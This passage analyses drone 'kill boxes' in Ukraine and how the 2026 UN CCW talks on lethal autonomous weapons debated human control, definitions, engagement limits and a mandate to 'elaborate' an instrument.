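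Fink and Westlake write that once communications begin to fail, there may be little chance to correct poor intelligence, and autonomy can speed up the consequences. The admission is notable because one of them co-founded Swarmer, and it applies most strongly to a kill box.

Mako expects that commanders will soon feel that removing people from the decision is a practical necessity. Tollast's evidence suggests that they will have alternatives in many cases. High-definition video can suddenly degrade after a few kilometres, but relay drones can pass it on, and newer transmitters reach ten kilometres or more, which covers most drone engagements in Ukraine. Longer range does not by itself protect a link from jamming, though, and a relay gives the enemy another radio to jam. Mako adds that drones that attack without a link may leave few operator logs or video recordings, so investigators would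 struggle to establish what the drones attacked and whether the attack was lawful.

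## How the two sides of the UN talks argue from battlefield use

Participants in the UN talks also disagree about whether drawing a kill box counts as human control. States discuss LAWS under the CCW, a framework treaty with separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). From 2024 to 2026 the parties' Group of Governmental Experts drafted "elements of an instrument" on LAWS, under a mandate that left open whether the instrument would be legally binding.

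Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, counted 98 states in favour of one by November 2026 (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Supporters argue that such weapons are already in use and that people are losing control over force. Sceptics, including the United States, Russia, Israel and Türkiye, reply that international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, already covers these weapons.

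### Who names Gaza, Ukraine or swarms

The UN expert group spent the afternoon of 1 September 2026 on four paragraphs about human control. None of the 29 speakers mentioned Gaza, the war in Ukraine or drone swarms, according to an automatic transcript of the session (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). Panama's delegate came closest to arguing from battlefield use when she recalled that states had set up the talks ten years earlier as a preventive measure and added that "we do know that these weapons are being used".

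Ukraine's delegate didn't mention drones either, although his country's units have software that can select targets inside a box. He wanted to keep the requirement that people determine, from an attack's anticipated effects, that it will comply with IHL. He also warned that "certain actors" could exploit a text that left control undefined. His position does not rule out kill boxes. Kupriienko's condition that the area be free of civilians could count as such a determination if one determination may cover everything the drones attack there.

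Campaigners mention battlefield use more often, but in hardly more detail. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) refers to "growing reports" of deployment. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) quotes a statement in which Nicole van Rooijen, who heads Stop Killer Robots, spoke of autonomous weapons technology on the battlefield, "including AI in the targeting cycle". That phrase also covers software that only recommends targets. Writers had already confused such software with the 2021 swarm. Activists in an Associated Press report carried by ABC News make the narrower claim that drones that can strike independently have appeared in a few conflict zones, but not on a wide scale.

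Press coverage of the talks in March 2026 did name wars, listing Ukraine, Gaza, Sudan, and Iran and the Gulf, but in connection with AI-assisted, semi-autonomous weapons in general. The researcher Kallenborn cited the Gaza swarm specifically when he called for new rules in 2021. A delegate who refers only to "current conflicts" avoids relying on the thin evidence about any one operation, but also gives other delegations nothing to check.

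### The case for new rules

Norway's delegate argued most clearly that control is eroding, saying that as technology improves, armed forces can delegate more of the tasks people used to carry out, and the human role in the use of force shrinks. Sri Lanka's delegate added that existing law was not designed for "algorithmic warfare". Commanders must distinguish combatants from civilians, recognise surrender, and judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and in her view machines cannot do this reasoning. She also pointed out that guilt for a war crime depends on a person's intent and knowledge, which are hard to establish if the commander's part was purely technical.

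The evidence from Ukraine supports this argument only in part. Kill boxes show that a commander can already hand over the choice of individual targets. But assigning more drones to each operator does not in itself mean that control is eroding, because a pilot in Lasar's Group may have five bombers and still line up every strike.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for IHL, wants two rules that go beyond existing law. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because it is hard to imagine realistic combat in which they would not endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. It would also limit other autonomous weapons to striking "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships. A tank remains a military objective, whereas a civilian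 bus that carries troops is one only while it does so and may be civilian again by the time a weapon strikes it.

Under these two rules, an operator could still send drones into a defined area to look for tanks, but not for infantry. That would severely restrict units that use drones against soldiers in trenches, unless a person selected each target. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) argued for the ban on targeting people again on 3 December, after the talks ended.

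### The case for existing law

At a preparatory meeting in September, Russia's delegate said that IHL applies fully to these weapons and that he saw no convincing argument for further restrictions, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He called human control important but wanted each state to decide what form it takes. He also expected LAWS to reduce the harm done in war. Austria's delegate warned at the same meeting that "a myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law. Her concern seems justified. If every state defines control for itself, one can require approval of each target while another requires approval only of an area the size of a town, and both can say that they exercise human control.

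Israel's delegate gave more detail, saying that people can exercise judgement through the system's design, the limits set for its operation, mission planning and the decision to activate it, without supervising it continuously. He therefore objected to wording that might require a human determination "in each specific use". Yet the IDF told Haaretz in June 2026 that every strike by its large drones requires an individual human assessment. The two statements are compatible, because an army can adopt a policy that its government refuses to accept as a legal requirement, but the army can then drop that policy without breaking any rule.

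Türkiye, where the maker of the Kargu-2 is based, joined the consensus on the Group's report with reservations. Its delegate said for the record that the phrase "control and human judgment" set no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control. She also said that the report should not become the basis for a binding treaty, and that she understood the text to allow autonomous functions within mission parameters a person had authorised beforehand.

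The American position is less permissive than the campaigners' criticism suggests. In the United Nations session on human control, the US delegate said three measures are always necessary under the existing law on attacks: a responsible human chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and steps to limit harm to civilians. He also found one phrase in the draft too weak because it required only that those responsible "can" limit a weapon's effects. He wanted them to actually do so where the law requires it.

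The US delegate was much more cautious about what happens after launch. Ireland had worried about long gaps between a person's judgement and the weapon's effects, which is the main difficulty with a kill box. He proposed measures to redirect, suspend or cancel an attack, but only "to the extent feasible". If jamming cuts the link to the operator, cancelling may no longer be feasible, so an attack that nobody could stop would not necessarily break the rule. The commander would still have had to assess the box before launch, but that assessment may not protect a farmer who drives into it later.

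### One mortar, two approvals

The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a LAWS as a combination of one or more weapons and other technology that can identify, select and attack a target "without intervention by a human operator". A system still counted as a LAWS even if an operator had set its target parameters.

States later added wording about a "specific group of targets". According to the United Nations transcript, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the Group, explained on 4 September 2026 that the phrase means targets that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If they specify only a class of targets and the system determines which members to attack, the system is still a LAWS. The American directive makes almost the same distinction.

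Suppose a crew sends a scout drone and two bomber drones to destroy a mortar that another drone has just filmed in a clearing. The operator marks the mortar's position on the map. The scout flies ahead, and software decides which bomber drops its load first. People have determined the target, so the chair's explanation suggests that the drones fall outside the definition.

Now suppose the crew knows only that a mortar is firing from somewhere in a wood. The operator marks the whole wood and lets the drones attack any mortar they find. The drones are now a LAWS, because the operator has approved a class of targets and the software chooses which ones to attack. Checking the wood for civilians beforehand would not change that. The operator ratio is one to three in both cases, so it can't be used to tell whether a weapon meets the definition.

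Even with the clearing marked, the drones may still meet the definition, because the chair also stressed that it depends on what a system "is capable of", whatever its designers intended. Swarmer's software can run either with targets picked by an operator or with a kill box. If capability is the test, the drones are a LAWS even over the clearing, because the same software could have searched the wood. But if the crew's choice decides it, the same three drones can change from a LAWS to an ordinary weapon between missions.

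In den Bosch said delegations should read the provisions together, which leaves this case unresolved. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an analysis on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?". Two governments could accept this wording and still classify Swarmer's drones differently.

A mark on a map can also be ambiguous. If the operator marks a 400-metre trench and the drones bomb along its length, the crew has chosen the trench as the target. If the drones instead fly to the trench and pick out individual soldiers, the crew has in effect drawn a long, narrow box.

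None of this makes the search of the wood illegal. The December draft prohibits using a LAWS if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as IHL requires, but it allows other uses under conditions. If the drones do not meet the definition of a LAWS, those conditions do not apply to them, though IHL still does.

### Control over the weapon or over its effects

The sharpest exchange on 1 September was about an Irish proposal that people must keep the capacity to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore's delegate replied that this seemed to require constant human control, which she said contradicts the idea of autonomy and is impossible in practice. Her example was air defence, where a person may have only seconds to react to an incoming threat. Finland's delegate added that every weapon has a point of no return, after which nobody can call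 off the attack, though an autonomous weapon's own software might still abort it.

Air defence is a strong example because the speed of the threat determines how fast the operator must respond. It is a poor guide to drones that search a wood for an hour, because their operator may have plenty of time to notice a change and call them back if the link works. Norway's delegate made a similar distinction in principle. As she read the Irish proposal, it did not require constant control, but if the law demands a new judgement when circumstances change, people must be able to apply that judgement to the weapon. IHL already requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians, so she did not accept that a decision before activation would always be enough.

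The ICRC looked for common ground. Its delegate said that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. An operator might control the effects without intervening after launch, for example by choosing a remote area, a short time limit and a target that software is unlikely to confuse with anything civilian. If traffic could enter the wood within the hour, the operator would need a smaller area, a shorter search or a reliable way to stop the drones. This test is more useful than asking whether a person was "in the loop", but it depends on how well the operator can predict what the software will do.

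Bangladesh's delegate accepted indirect control but feared that it could become "merely remote or procedural". He wanted people to assess the circumstances of the attack as well as the general legality of the weapon. Pakistan's delegate described how the draft wording could lead to what Bangladesh feared. A commander who decides in good faith beforehand that an attack will be lawful might satisfy the rule even with no means of restraining the drones afterwards. The delegate distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is the ability to act. For example, a conscientious operator whose radio link has failed has taken care but cannot restrain the drones.

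### The limit on engagements

The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS contained a measure that would have directly affected kill boxes. It listed limits on the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and "the number of engagements that LAWS can undertake autonomously" as ways to control a weapon's effects. By 1 September 2026, the version that the chair showed the delegations no longer included the limit on the number of engagements.

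Nigeria, Norway and the ICRC asked for its return, and the ICRC's delegate said Portugal, Ireland and Egypt had done the same that morning. Norway's delegate conceded that the broader phrase "scale of operation" already covered it, but thought an explicit limit gave more practical guidance, because the weapon would need a new authorisation once it reached the limit. Denmark's delegate welcomed the deletion. China's delegate wanted to remove scale, duration and geographical scope as well, leaving only the types of targets.

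In the wood, one approval without a limit could cover as many mortars as the drones had bombs for. A limit of two engagements would stop the drones after the second mortar until the operator approved more. That approval would take some of the operator's time and require a working link, so under heavy jamming the remaining drones might have to return with their bombs. Armies would call that a loss of military effectiveness, while supporters of the limit would say the rule is meant to have that effect.

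It is also unclear how the limit applies to swarms, because the draft does not define an engagement. If each of ten drones may attack once, the group can make ten attacks on a single approval, but if the limit applies to the group, it can make only one. Since a LAWS can combine "one or more weapons", a closely coordinated swarm could arguably count as a single system with a single limit. Ten drones that merely share an operator would be harder to count as one system, so the difference between a swarm and multi-drone control could have legal consequences.

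Negotiators kept changing the text until the end. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised draft dated 3 September and then the final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The Group adopted the report by consensus on 4 September by the official date, although Human Rights Watch put the end of the meeting in the early hours of 5 September. (The chair had proposed that they "stop the clock".)

According to Human Rights Watch, the report affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, but no longer refers to design and development, ethical considerations, or the predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability of the weapons. Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. The Human Rights Watch summary does not mention the limit on engagements, so it is unclear whether Norway and the others got it restored.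 Removing the reference to predictability matters for kill boxes either way, because an operator who cannot predict how the software will behave can hardly anticipate the effects of an attack.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The report went to the CCW's review conference in November. By September, 76 states had supported moving to negotiations, 70 of them CCW parties, a majority of the membership. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed that the conference launch negotiations. But under the consensus rule, a majority could not adopt the proposal.

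Løvold, who writes for a newsletter published by the advocacy group Lex International, followed how the wording changed on the last night. At around two in the morning on 21 November, the draft on screen was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. In Løvold's account, Russia refused the decisive word, though he also holds the United States responsible and openly supports a treaty.

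Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half full or half empty, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News. The parties now have until 2028 to draw up an instrument. They have not decided whether it will be legally binding, and any party can still stop it from being binding.
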